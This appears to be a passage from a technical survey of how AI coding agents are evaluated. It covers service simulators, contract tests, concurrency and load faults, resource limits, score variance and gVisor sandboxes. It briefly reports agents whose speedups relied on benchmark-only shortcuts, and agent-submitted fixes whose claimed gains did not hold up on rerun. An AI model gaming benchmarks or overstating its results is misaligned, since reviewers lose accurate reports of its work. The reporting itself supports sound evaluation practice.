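A simulated service can return replies that have the right format but the wrong values. One simulation method finds the most similar recorded request and inserts details from the new request into the recorded reply. In Zhang's eight scenarios for Sock Shop's payment service, this produced the right status codes, fields and data types every time, but the right values in only three scenarios.

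A simulated service can give exactly the same reply as the real one and still have the wrong state. In *EnvSimBench*, when a call made three or more changes, between 50% and 64% of the wrong states for four of the models came with a reply that matched the real one exactly. In the booking example, too, the language model's reply to the update matches the real service's, and only the later call reveals the error.

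A simulated service can also track the state correctly but return its reply in the wrong format. When simulating a tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often returned just the message "Security not found", while the real tool returned a record containing this message and a field marking the call as failed. An agent would understand either reply, but a program that looks up the field would crash on the simulated one.

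A useful comparison of a simulated service with the real one should send both the same sequence of calls, read back everything the calls could have changed, and check the values that a program would act on.

### Test accounts and contract tests

A real test account on the live service avoids many of these problems. It should contain only invented data, and its token should have the same permissions as the production token. Where possible, the evaluator should keep the token out of the agent's sandbox and supply it only when the verifier runs the finished program. The program could still misuse the token then, so the token's permissions need to be narrow. Some companies offer a separate test version of their service, but this is also an imitation and may have looser limits than the live service.

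Running every test on a live account would be slow, and rate limits might prevent it. A contract test lets developers keep a fast simulator and check it regularly. It specifies what a service must return for particular requests, and the same test runs against both the simulator and the live service. For the booking program, it could work as follows:

1. Using the test account, create a booking at 10:00, move it to 11:00, read the schedule and delete the booking.
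2. Check which fields each reply contains, and that 11:00 is taken and 10:00 is free.
3. Repeat the update with an expired token and with one that may only read, and expect 401 and 403.
4. Run the same calls and checks against the simulator, and correct it wherever the results differ.

Li and colleagues' tests work in much the same way, but they compare the simulator with saved replies from the live service instead of calling it each time. The researchers captured or refreshed those replies within two weeks of their evaluation. The service could change over a longer period, so the tests have to call it again on a schedule.

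Zhang points out that contract tests cover only the requests someone thought to include. A contract with a single $50 payment would have missed Sock Shop's limit, so it should also include refusals and values on both sides of any known threshold. If a service has no test environment, a read-only token still allows a few harmless live calls. Creating and changing records would remain untested until someone can try them on an account where mistakes do no damage.

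## Which failures appear only with real data and many simultaneous users?

Some faults appear only when a program handles years of accumulated data or hundreds of users at once. A contract test on a live account can show that a booking program uses the service correctly, but it doesn't reveal these faults because the test account has only a handful of invented bookings and one caller.

### What a fresh sandbox leaves out

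Evaluators often reset files and databases so that one attempt doesn't affect the next. *ProcArena* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests models on writing procedures that run inside a database, and it restores the database before every task. Production databases and file systems, however, keep the changes left by earlier use.

| What production has | Example of a failure | A test that could expose it |
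|---|---|---|
| Leftover files | A crash leaves a lock file behind, and the program won't start while that file exists | Kill the program partway through a job and start it again |
| Restricted permissions | The program can't delete files that another account created | Run it under an account with production's permissions |
| Malformed rows | One customer's birth date is 31 February, and the nightly export stops there | Add rows with missing, duplicate and impossible values |
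| Old schema versions | Customers who registered before 2021 have no phone number, and the program assumes that everyone has one | Create the old database, fill it, then upgrade it |
| Large tables | A search reads every row, which is quick for 100 rows and slow for 100 million | Fill the table to its production size |

A database's schema is its structure of tables and columns. Upgrading it is risky because old and new copies of a program may run side by side for a few minutes. If the new version renames the column `phone` to `mobile`, the old copies fail immediately. A sandbox that creates the newest schema from scratch never goes through this transition. The safe method is to add the new column, move the program over to it, and remove the old column later.

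Most of these tests need only a few extra rows or files, so they are easy to add to an ordinary sandbox. Large tables take more resources, but small tables also show signs of some of the faults that large ones cause.

### One query per row

Suppose an agent writes a page that lists orders with each customer's name. The program sends one query to get the orders, then another query for each order to get the name. Developers call this the N+1 query problem. If every query takes 2 milliseconds, the total is:

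time = (1 + number of orders) × 2 ms

With 20 orders, the program sends 21 queries and takes 42 milliseconds. With 20,000 orders, it sends 20,001 queries and takes 40 seconds. The page is correct both times, so a functional test passes. *Querying Graph-Relational Data* (2025), a paper on query languages, notes that the problem often goes unnoticed until a system holds a lot of data. The usual fix is to request all the names in one query, which brings the total to two however long the list is.

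Counting the queries in a small sandbox will reveal the fault, but timing the page won't, because 42 milliseconds is fast. If the number of queries rises from 21 to 41 when the test data grows from 20 orders to 40, the program is sending one query per row.

*ProcArena* shows how much you can miss by measuring only time. In its optimisation tasks, seven models each received 120 slow but correct procedures for PostgreSQL and 120 for Oracle, two widely used database systems. Some contained this kind of repeated lookup. The researchers filled the tables to a set size, timed each answer five times, and counted the operations the database performed.

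Most answers were as fast as the reference procedure or faster. One from GPT-5.4 Mini took only about 3% longer than the reference, well within the measurement noise, even though it performed 516 times as many operations. GLM-5.2's two worst PostgreSQL answers performed 1,058 and 4,445 times as many operations as the reference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues expect such answers to be slow at production volumes, but they did not run them at those volumes.

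These extreme cases seem to be rare. GLM-5.2 averaged 0.02 on the work measure, where 1 means matching the reference, but that doesn't mean nearly all its answers were wasteful. The researchers used a harmonic mean, which a few very bad results can dominate. Even if 118 answers had matched the reference and only the two worst had not, the mean would be 120 / (118 + 1,058 + 4,445), or 0.02.

### An index that stops the shop

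An agent may speed up a slow search by adding an index, a structure that lets the database find rows without reading the whole table. On a tiny table, PostgreSQL builds one almost instantly. On a very large table, the build can take many hours. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE INDEX*, an ordinary build lets other users read the table but blocks them from adding, changing or deleting rows until it finishes. During a ten-minute build on its orders table, an online shop can't record new orders.

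The alternative, `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY`, lets writes continue. It takes longer because PostgreSQL has to scan the table twice and wait for certain transactions to finish. (A transaction is a group of operations that the database applies together or not at all.) The command also has some awkward properties:

- It can't run inside a transaction, so it fails in upgrade tools that wrap every change in one.
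- If the build fails, it leaves behind an invalid index that slows down writes without helping searches. Someone has to drop or rebuild it.
- A unique index, which forbids duplicate values, can start rejecting duplicates before it is ready for searches.

Testing on a full-size copy of the database would show that the index build is slow, but it would show the blocked writes only if something tried to add orders during the build. Scanning upgrade scripts for ordinary index builds on existing tables takes less work and needs no data, but it would also flag small tables, where an ordinary build does no harm.

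### Two buyers and one item

Suppose a shop has one copy of a book left, and two customers order it at almost the same moment. For each order, the program reads the number of copies in stock, checks that it is above zero, subtracts one, saves the result and confirms the sale.

| Step | Buyer A's request | Buyer B's request | Stock in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a stock of 1 | | 1 |
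| 2 | | Reads a stock of 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Writes 0 and confirms | | 0 |
| 4 | | Writes 0 and confirms | 0 |

The shop has sold the same book twice. In a sequential test, A's request finishes before B's begins, so B reads a stock of 0 and the program correctly refuses the sale. Repeating the test a thousand times, or letting B go first, gives the same result. The two reads and two writes can occur in six orders, two of which are sequential. In the other four, both requests read the stock before either writes it, so the shop oversells.

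This fault is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on timing. Database researchers call this kind a lost update. *Anomaly Pattern-guided Transaction Bug Testing in Relational Databases* (2025) describes it as one transaction reading a value, another changing it and committing, and the first then overwriting the change. A database's isolation level controls how far simultaneous transactions can affect each other. The paper lists two levels that prevent lost updates, repeatable read and serializable. PostgreSQL uses a weaker level by default. At the stricter levels, it cancels one of the two transactions, and the program must be able to retry it.

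A simpler fix combines the check and the change in one statement:

```sql
UPDATE items SET stock = stock - 1 WHERE id = 7 AND stock > 0;
```

PostgreSQL locks the row while A's request changes it. B's request waits, then changes nothing because the stock is now 0. The program must check that a row changed before it confirms the sale.

### Making the race happen

A test can send both orders at once and require exactly one to succeed, but faulty code may still pass by luck. If the gap between reading and writing is 1 millisecond, and two requests arrive at random times within the same second, they collide only about 0.2% of the time. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that adds a random delay of less than 0.1 seconds before statements that may race. Adding such a delay between the read and the write would raise the chance of a collision to about 10%.

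A random delay doesn't guarantee that the bug will appear, although *KISS Sorcar* describes it as then appearing deterministically. The test can guarantee the collision by pausing each request after it reads the stock until the other has read it too. The pause needs a time limit. Otherwise the test would hang on a correct program that locks the item first, because the second request can't read the stock until the first has finished.

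The test also has to accept every legitimate outcome, since either buyer may get the book. *CoAgent* (2026), which studies AI agents working on shared data, accepts any result that could have come from running the agents one at a time, in any order. Its two source benchmarks had no tasks that compete for the same object, so the researchers took five tasks from each and hand-wrote a conflicting partner for every one. The paper covers conflicts between agents at work, but the same rule for accepting results works for users of a finished program.

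Back-end benchmarks, which test the server side of an application, mostly check whether it works correctly. *ABC-Bench* (2026) scores 224 tasks solely by whether the service answers requests correctly. *BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had models build 56 services and scored them in a similar way. GPT-5.5 passed every test on 55.4% of the services at first, and on 28.6% after the researchers added 640 tests to the original 7,250. Inconsistent state was among the main causes of failure. The drop came from the added tests rather than heavier traffic, so many generated services apparently mishandle their data even without many simultaneous users.

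### How many requests at once?

A race needs only two badly timed requests, but other failures depend on the amount of traffic. Little's law, named after John Little, who published a proof in 1961, gives the average number of requests in progress:

requests in progress = arrival rate × average duration

If 200 requests arrive each second and each takes 0.25 seconds, 50 are in progress on average. Over ten seconds, 2,000 requests arrive and need a total of 500 seconds of processing, so the server must handle an average of 50 at a time to keep up.

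Programs usually keep a pool of open database connections, which requests borrow and return. If the pool has 20 connections, and each request takes 0.25 seconds and holds a connection throughout, the pool can serve at most 80 requests a second. If 200 arrive each second, the queue grows by 120 a second. After ten seconds, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 seconds. A test that sends one request at a time uses only one connection, so it never reaches the limit.

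A pool of 50 connections would match average demand but leave no spare connections for bursts. Enlarging the pool also puts more load on the database, which has its own limits. Holding each connection for less time may work better. If a request uses the database for only 0.05 of its 0.25 seconds and returns the connection promptly, 200 requests a second need an average of ten connections.

The problems caused by large tables and heavy traffic compound each other. With 20 orders per page, 20 connections could serve the N+1 page about 476 times a second, but with 20,000 orders per page, they could serve it only once every two seconds. A load test on small tables would therefore greatly overestimate capacity.

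A lock limits throughput in the same way as a pool with one slot. If every request holds the same lock for 5 milliseconds, the program can't handle more than 200 requests a second, however many processors the server has.

### Do agents find the bottleneck?

An agent misjudged this kind of lock in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers created 65 tasks by adding known performance faults to seven open-source applications, each made of services that call each other over a network. Each agent received the code and a script that simulates mixed user traffic, and had two hours to make the application faster without adding hardware or removing features such as security checks. The researchers then redeployed the application, tested its functions, and measured its average response time under the same traffic.

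The score is the share of the lost speed that the agent recovered, limited to between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × (time with faults − time after the agent's changes) / (time with faults − original time)

In a banking application, for example, the faults raised the average response time from 9.22 to 13.81 milliseconds. One agent brought it down to 9.04 and scored 100.

Three agent programs, each paired with three models (GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro), attempted every task three times, for 1,755 runs in total. The best combination of program and model had an average score of 42.0. Of the 982 runs that scored zero, 48.7% produced working code that followed the rules but did not make the application faster.

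A lock made requests to a media-review application take turns making five reads from a cache. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek, judged from the code that the reads were quick and left them alone. Each read was quick, but with many requests queuing for the lock, the response time was 141 times as long as it should have been. It was still about six seconds after the agent's other changes. The agent could have run the traffic script, but its instructions did not explicitly call for any measurement.

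Measurement seems to help. Claude Code with Qwen raised its average score from 39.4 to 47.7 when it had a tool that runs the load and records where the time goes. In a hotel-booking application, the tool showed that one database path took 22.2 seconds under load and an alternative took 10.8 milliseconds, so the agent fixed the right fault. However, the improvement comes from a single run of the benchmark, and scores fell on two of the seven applications.

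The faults were artificial because real ones were hard to find. A search of more than 10,000 code changes found only 15 suitable repairs. When reviewers tried to distinguish 12 artificial faults from 12 real ones, they were right 47.2% of the time, about as often as by guessing. This suggests the artificial faults were realistic, although 24 cases is a small sample. The benchmark also left out the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so agents can probably do better than 42%.

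### Fifty hours of traffic

Those tests last only minutes once the application is running. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (Santos, Andrade and Natella, 2025) looked for faults that take much longer to develop. The researchers used Bolt, a tool that generates web applications from instructions, to create four services: an image converter, a password manager for credit cards, a process monitor and a tool that checks whether other services are online. All four passed their functional tests. The researchers then used a second computer to send requests to each service for 50 hours.

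Memory use grew during all four tests. For the credit-card application, it rose by about 1.5 gigabytes, or 30 megabytes an hour. In a five-minute test, the increase would have been only 2.5 megabytes, which is easy to dismiss. At that rate, a server with 2 gigabytes of free memory would run out in less than three days.

The evidence that the services became slower is weaker. Response times trended upwards for two services and downwards for the other two. The largest increase, for the image converter, is also unclear. It is 770 milliseconds an hour in the text, but the table can be read as 0.77 milliseconds. Over 50 hours, the first figure would add 38 seconds to a request and the second would add 38 milliseconds.

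Santos and colleagues measured memory use across the whole computer, so some of the growth may have been caching by the operating system rather than a leak in the application. The study is a good reason to run long tests, but it can't show that agents write leakier code than people do, because it included no human-written services for comparison.

The test also didn't simulate heavy traffic, because the load generator used ten threads and so had at most ten requests in progress at once. If each thread waits for a reply before sending its next request, as is normal with this kind of tool, a slow server also receives fewer requests. To reproduce overload, a load test has to keep sending requests at the planned rate even when replies are late.

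Load tests should report the slowest 1% of requests as well as the average, because the average can hide very slow requests. If 99 requests take 50 milliseconds and one takes five seconds, the average is only about 100 milliseconds.

### Trying every order

A load test may never produce the order of events that triggers a race. Controlled scheduling sets which thread runs next instead of leaving it to chance. A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a program runs at the same time. Model checking tries every possible order within set limits.

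*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 115 problems in concurrent Java programming, 43 adapted from a textbook and 72 added as variants. The model checker Java Pathfinder ran each program through different thread orders to check for races, deadlocks (where threads wait for each other forever) and crashes. GPT-5 did best, with 77.4% of its programs passing on the first attempt, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 67.8%. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

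Of Claude Opus 4.1's 37 failures, seven were races and five were deadlocks. Another 15 were termination errors, a category for problems in the checker itself or its environment, so some of those programs may have been correct.

Passing the check doesn't prove that a program is correct either. The researchers read 115 of the programs that had passed and found errors in nine, including four that used the wrong variables. The checker looks for general symptoms, not for whether the program does what it should. For example, a shop program could lock the stock while reading it, release the lock, and lock it again while writing. A race detector would find no unprotected access, yet both buyers could still read a stock of one. Catching this error requires an explicit rule, such as that the shop never confirms more orders than it has books.

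Checking every possible order of steps also quickly becomes impractical. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in more than five trillion. Model checkers can skip many equivalent orders, but Huang and colleagues still had to limit the number of threads and repetitions. They also left out problems that involve a database, where the two buyers' race occurs.

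For larger programs, agents can write targeted tests instead. *ConCovUp* (2026) first analyses the code to find memory that several threads share, then has agents write tests that access it. On nine libraries, its tests covered 68.1% of accesses to shared memory, compared with 36.6% for ordinary Claude Code. These figures don't measure how many bugs the tests find.

### Do reported speedups last?

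Agents already submit performance fixes to real projects, often claiming a speedup. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, identified 1,262 of these fixes in 582 public repositories, and only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. One that did was for the scheduling software Cal.com, where a function took about six seconds to process hundreds of date ranges. The agent reported cutting this to about 70 milliseconds and added a test with a large set of ranges and a two-second time limit.

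The researchers reran 30 fixes that maintainers had accepted. Eighteen worked as well as claimed, three helped less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or slowed the program. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the existing tests did not cover. All 30 had changed a test, so they may not represent accepted fixes in general. Still, a project's own tests can't reliably show that an optimisation works or that it is safe.

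*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by measuring speed and correctness separately. Its 498 tasks come from nine Python libraries for data analysis and scientific computing. Each task has a realistic slow workload for measuring speed, and the library's own tests check correctness. If an expert made the workload five times as fast and an agent makes it 1.2 times as fast, the agent scores 1.2 / 5, or 0.24. The best model in the paper, Claude 4.5 Opus, averaged 0.225. By June 2026, LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* (2026) listed a score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3.

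A realistic workload still tests code under only one set of conditions. Cui and Ma (2026) found in *PERFOPT-Bench* that some of the largest speedups came from shortcuts that worked only on the benchmark. *SWE-Opt* (2026) makes such shortcuts harder to use by varying the size and properties of the input across its 102 cases.

None of these experiments ran the same agent-written program in both a sandbox and production with real users. They show that the faults exist and that functional tests miss them, but not how often a program that passes in the sandbox fails under load.

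### Copying production data or inventing it

The most realistic test data is a copy of production data, including its malformed rows and old records. Companies usually mask such a copy by replacing names, addresses and other identifying details. A customer who becomes "Customer 81" in one table must also be "Customer 81" in the others, or the program can't match customers with their orders.

Masking a copy of real data can remove the irregularities that make it useful for testing. If a program fails on the apostrophe in "O'Brien", replacing the name with "Smith" hides the bug. A better masking tool would change the letters but keep the apostrophe, the length and any stray spaces.

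A masked copy can also leave people identifiable. A postcode, a birth date and a list of purchases may point to one person even without a name, and customers sometimes type personal details into comment fields. Rules about where data can be kept may still apply, like the one that kept Weber and colleagues' exam data in Switzerland. Agents add another risk because the rows they read usually go to the company that runs the model. As with a live token, it is safer to give the masked copy only to the verifier. Error messages need the same care if the agent will read them before trying again.

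Generated data avoids most of these privacy problems. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company in New York City because real company databases are too sensitive to release. The simulation draws on public data, industry research and regulatory filings, and includes 81 million orders for 2024, along with fraud and promotional incentives. The best of 14 models scored at least 95 points on only 34.8% of the 210 data-analysis tasks. This result does not isolate the effect of the database's size, because the tasks also require agents to combine facts from many tables.

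Generated data needs a realistic distribution as well as a realistic size. A million orders spread evenly over 10,000 customers gives each customer 100 orders, and a page that lists them will load quickly. In a real shop, one wholesale buyer might have 200,000 orders, and that customer's page might never finish loading. Developers can often get the distribution from production as summary statistics, without copying individual records. But generated data contains only the oddities that someone thought to include, so a masked copy of production data is better at revealing unexpected ones.

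Giving each of 1,000 sandboxes its own copy of a 500-gigabyte database would take 500 terabytes of storage. Snapshots greatly reduce this, because all the sandboxes share the original and each stores only its own changes.

### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how a program responds. Suppose the shop program first reduces the stock and then records the order in a separate operation. If the server loses power in between, the stock count is one book lower but there is no order for it. A test can kill the program at that point, restart it, and check that the database has both changes or neither. Putting both changes in one transaction fixes the fault.

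Other tests can fill the disk, cut a database connection or make a query hang. They need little data and few users, so they run well in an ordinary sandbox, but someone has to choose which faults to introduce. A sensible first choice is a fault between two changes that must happen together.

Load tests take much more time. The four tests by Santos and colleagues took 200 hours to run, and the 1,755 runs by Zhang, Guan and colleagues could have used up to 3,510 hours of agent time. The hardware also has to be realistic, because a program that production could run easily can fail in a slow sandbox, and the slowness can change how often races occur.

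A team that checks many submissions could therefore run the less demanding tests on all of them: count queries at two table sizes, add malformed rows, force two requests to collide, and kill the program between related changes. It could reserve full-size data and sustained traffic for the versions it intends to release. The load test should match how the program will be used. A report that one accountant runs each month should be tested on the full table but not at 200 requests a second, while a ticket shop should be tested under both conditions.

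## How much do memory limits and isolation software change the score?

Changing only a sandbox's memory limit, or the software that isolates its container from the host, can change an agent's score on the same tasks. In the best-documented experiments, looser limits on memory and processors raised a score by six percentage points. A change of isolation software lowered the pass rate by 1.6 points until engineers fixed the faults that caused the drop.

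### Two memory settings

Systems that run containers usually have two memory settings. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the machine reserves for a container, and the kill limit is the amount of memory use at which the system terminates the container.

Suppose a task specifies 2 gigabytes of memory, and the agent's test suite needs 2.3 gigabytes for one second. If the guaranteed memory and the kill limit are both 2 gigabytes, the system kills the container and the run fails, even if the agent's code was correct. Raising only the kill limit to 6 gigabytes lets the container use some of the machine's unused memory for that second, and the run continues.

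Such spikes are normal for coding agents. *AgentCgroup* (2026), which measures agents' demands on the operating system, reports that the spikes last one or two seconds and that 98.5% of them happen while the agent runs a tool, such as an installer or a test suite. In the most extreme case, a task from the medical-imaging library pydicom, memory use averaged 264 megabytes and peaked at 4,060, or 15.4 times the average. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found peaks of only two to four times the average on other coding tasks, so one safety margin won't suit every benchmark.

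Reserving the peak amount of memory for every container would be wasteful. In the pydicom task, more than 90% of the reserved memory would sit idle on average. Operators therefore have a reason to set the guarantee low and the limit high. But a machine with 64 gigabytes can hold 32 containers with a guarantee of 2 gigabytes each, and if each may use up to 6, together they could try to use 192 gigabytes. If enough of them peak at once, the machine runs out of memory, and the system may kill a container that was within its own limit.

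### Anthropic's six settings

Anthropic noticed the problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Its cluster guaranteed each container the resources recommended for its task, but killed the container if it exceeded them. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers briefly exceed the recommended amount.

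In an experiment published in February 2026, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six settings, from this strict one to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It reports these results for three of the settings:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| As specified (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% | Slightly under 2 points higher, within the noise (p = 0.40) |
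| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Anthropic found that raising the memory limit to as much as three times the specification mainly prevented crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 percentage points, but few of the runs that no longer crashed went on to succeed.

Beyond that point, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost four. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than two points of that gain would still have to come from runs that hadn't crashed before.

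The Bayesian-network task described earlier, `bn-fit-modify`, helps to explain this. Under a tight memory limit, only agents that write the mathematics from scratch can pass. A generous limit makes the task easier because agents that install large packages can pass too. Success rates also rose markedly on `rstan-to-pystan` and `compile-compcert` when agents had more memory.

The threshold of three is approximate. The rise of nearly two points could be chance or a real effect, so Anthropic's conclusion that the benchmark gets more stable "without getting easier" goes slightly beyond its data. Terminal-Bench specifies processors as well as memory, and the published results don't separate their effects. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models, though the size varied. It has not rigorously tested models from other companies.

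### Choosing the limits

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed allocation and a kill limit for each task, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that meant a kill limit of three times the specification.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a different rule in *Benchmarks as Software*, when they repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks to make version 2.1. About eight of the 28 had resource or other environment problems. Where a limit was too tight, they generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the verifier had used. This rule is easy to check, but it only protects solutions that use resources much as the reference solution does. A correct solution that needs four times as much memory as the reference would still fail, just as correct Go patches failed offline when the cache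 held only the reference solution's modules.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 follows Anthropic's method more closely. Its maintainers first ran the tasks with generous resource limits, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached it. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The maintainers also require every trial to be rerun after any change to the agent's resources, because the old and new scores are no longer comparable.

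Time limits can matter more than memory limits. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues compared OpenAI's Codex harness with Terminus-2, a simple harness built for the benchmark. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to five. Terminus-2 had scored lower under the standard limits mainly because it was slower, not because it was less capable.

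Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, set tighter time limits than Terminal-Bench 4.0. For their collection of 82 difficult tasks, they typically allowed 1.2 times the fastest leading model's running time, or up to three hours if every model had failed. Of 1,476 runs, 453 ran out of time without producing an answer. A company that leaves agents working overnight would learn more from Terminal-Bench's eight-hour limit, while the tighter one suits a developer who is waiting for the result. Shi and colleagues also tell the agent how much time, memory, storage and processor capacity it has. This seems sensible for any benchmark, because an agent that knows it has only 2 gigabytes of memory can choose the approach that uses less of it on a task like `bn-fit-modify`.

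All of these limits apply while the agent works. The verifier should still run the finished program with production's limits.

### Is a two-point difference real?

An agent's score varies between runs even when the environment stays the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two levels of sampling randomness, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

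Turning off random word selection did not remove the variation, because small differences in rounding and in how a server groups requests still affect the output. On one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B without random selection produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task.

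How many runs it takes to detect a difference depends on its size. The researchers' figures match a standard formula:

runs per setting = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

The 2.8 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs under each setting, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

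In a smaller experiment, Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each at different memory limits. Scores rose steadily with available memory, but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. If scores on a full set of 500 tasks vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, scores on 227 would have one of about 2.2, and the difference between two ten-run averages would have a standard error of about one point. The gain is roughly one and a half times that, so chance could explain it. The steady rise makes that less likely, as would less variation in Anthropic's model than in the ones Bjarnason and colleagues tested. More memory should have only a small effect here, because SWE-bench tasks need less of it than Terminal-Bench tasks.

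Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the settings are published and match. That seems reasonable for Terminal-Bench, where moderate changes in resources moved the score by almost two points on top of the random variation. Repeating the runs averages out the random variation but not the effect of the settings, so even a hundred runs under a strict memory limit would only show how well the agent performs under that limit.

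### How gVisor stands in for the kernel

gVisor handles a container's system calls in place of the host's kernel mainly for security. If the kernel has a flaw, code in an ordinary container could use it to break out. gVisor runs its own kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host, so the code has far less direct contact with the real one.

gVisor therefore has to reproduce Linux in great detail. Besides system calls, this includes the virtual files under `/proc` and `/sys`, which programs read to learn about the machine. A missing file or a slightly different reply can send a program down an unusual path. System calls also take longer, which changes the timing of everything that uses them.

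Tencent, the Chinese technology company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, its engineers Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) compared gVisor with ordinary Linux containers on 74,379 cases from ten datasets. The pass rate was 86.78% in the ordinary containers and 85.18% under gVisor. AI agents read the logs and source code to diagnose the differences, and engineers reviewed their proposals. After a round of fixes, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%.

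About 13% of the cases failed even in the native runs on ordinary Linux. Someone who had tested only gVisor might have blamed it for those failures.

### Near-equal totals, unequal datasets

The final totals differ by only 0.13 points. The table gives the rates for each dataset, and its last column converts the remaining difference into an approximate number of cases.

| Dataset | Cases | Native Linux | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes | Passes gained or lost after fixes |
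|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% | −2 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% | +49 |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% | −65 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 93.00% | 92.67% | 93.00% | 0 |
| SWE-bench, unverified tasks | 1,794 | 97.94% | 97.94% | 97.94% | 0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 90.15% | 90.97% | 90.97% | +6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100.00% | 99.60% | 100.00% | 0 |
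| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% | +37 |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% | +94 |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% | −23 |
| Total | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% | +96 |

gVisor passed about 186 more cases than native Linux on four datasets and about 90 fewer on three others. At least 276 verdicts must therefore have differed, nearly three times the net figure of 96. The true number could be higher, because gains and losses can also cancel within a dataset.

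Even 276 is under 0.4% of all the cases, so the engineers' conclusion that gVisor barely affects correctness holds for the collection as a whole, but it is less safe for a single benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2, losing two of 89 tasks lowers the score by 2.25 points, which is enough to change a leaderboard ranking. About one in 30 of the Multi-SWE-RL cases that passed natively no longer passed under gVisor, although Tencent was still adapting its test system to that dataset.

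gVisor is unlikely to run Linux programs better than Linux does, so its gains need another explanation. Some tests pass and fail at random. The engineers also retried cases on the core datasets, and if they mostly retried those that had failed under gVisor, unreliable tests would have had more chances to pass there. They don't explain the gains themselves.

About 1,170 of the roughly 1,280 additional passes came from SWE-smith and Multi-SWE-RL. A few repositories supply many of the tasks, so one fix to gVisor could make hundreds of them pass.

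### Three failures with different causes

The file-synchronisation program Syncthing failed because of two faults in gVisor. Sixteen subtests stopped with the message "function not implemented" because gVisor had not implemented `copy_file_range`, a system call that copies data from one file to another. Another test emptied a file and waited for a notification that the file had changed, which gVisor never sent. After the engineers fixed both faults, the case passed consistently.

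A test of the email app Thunderbird for Android failed frequently under gVisor because the build tool Gradle could not delete a folder. The command ran Gradle's clean-up and the tests together with eight parallel workers, so one part of the project could be deleting a folder while another was still writing to it. gVisor's slower system calls made this race condition more likely to cause a failure, but it also did so in five of seven runs on native Linux. Someone who ran the native test only once might have seen it pass and blamed gVisor. Splitting the command into a clean-up step and a test step removed the race.

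One test in the website generator Jekyll failed about one time in three in any environment. Because of a mistake, the test didn't load a plug-in it needed. It passed only if another test had already loaded the plug-in, and the test framework ran the tests in random order. With one run under each system, the test would pass on native Linux and fail under gVisor 22% of the time (2/3 × 1/3).

Rerunning a failed case on native Linux would expose the last two problems, but one rerun isn't enough. Ten runs are a reasonable check, because a test that fails a third of the time passes ten times in a row only about 2% of the time.

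Some faults never show up as a failed test. gVisor mishandled `poll`, a call programs use to wait for input, which made the terminal program tmux use 96.6% of a processor core in each agent's container while doing nothing useful, compared with almost none on native Linux. An agent with a limited share of a processor would have had less left for its own work and might have run out of time. Fixing `poll` brought tmux's processor use down to zero.

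### Judging the same code in two sandboxes

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, took finished patches for SWE-bench Verified from two agents and judged each one in the official containers, then in their own lighter sandbox. Reusing the same patches meant that the agents' random choices could not affect the comparison. The lighter sandbox gives each task a private folder and a Python environment but no container image. It needs 89 gigabytes of storage for the benchmark, compared with 605 for the official containers.

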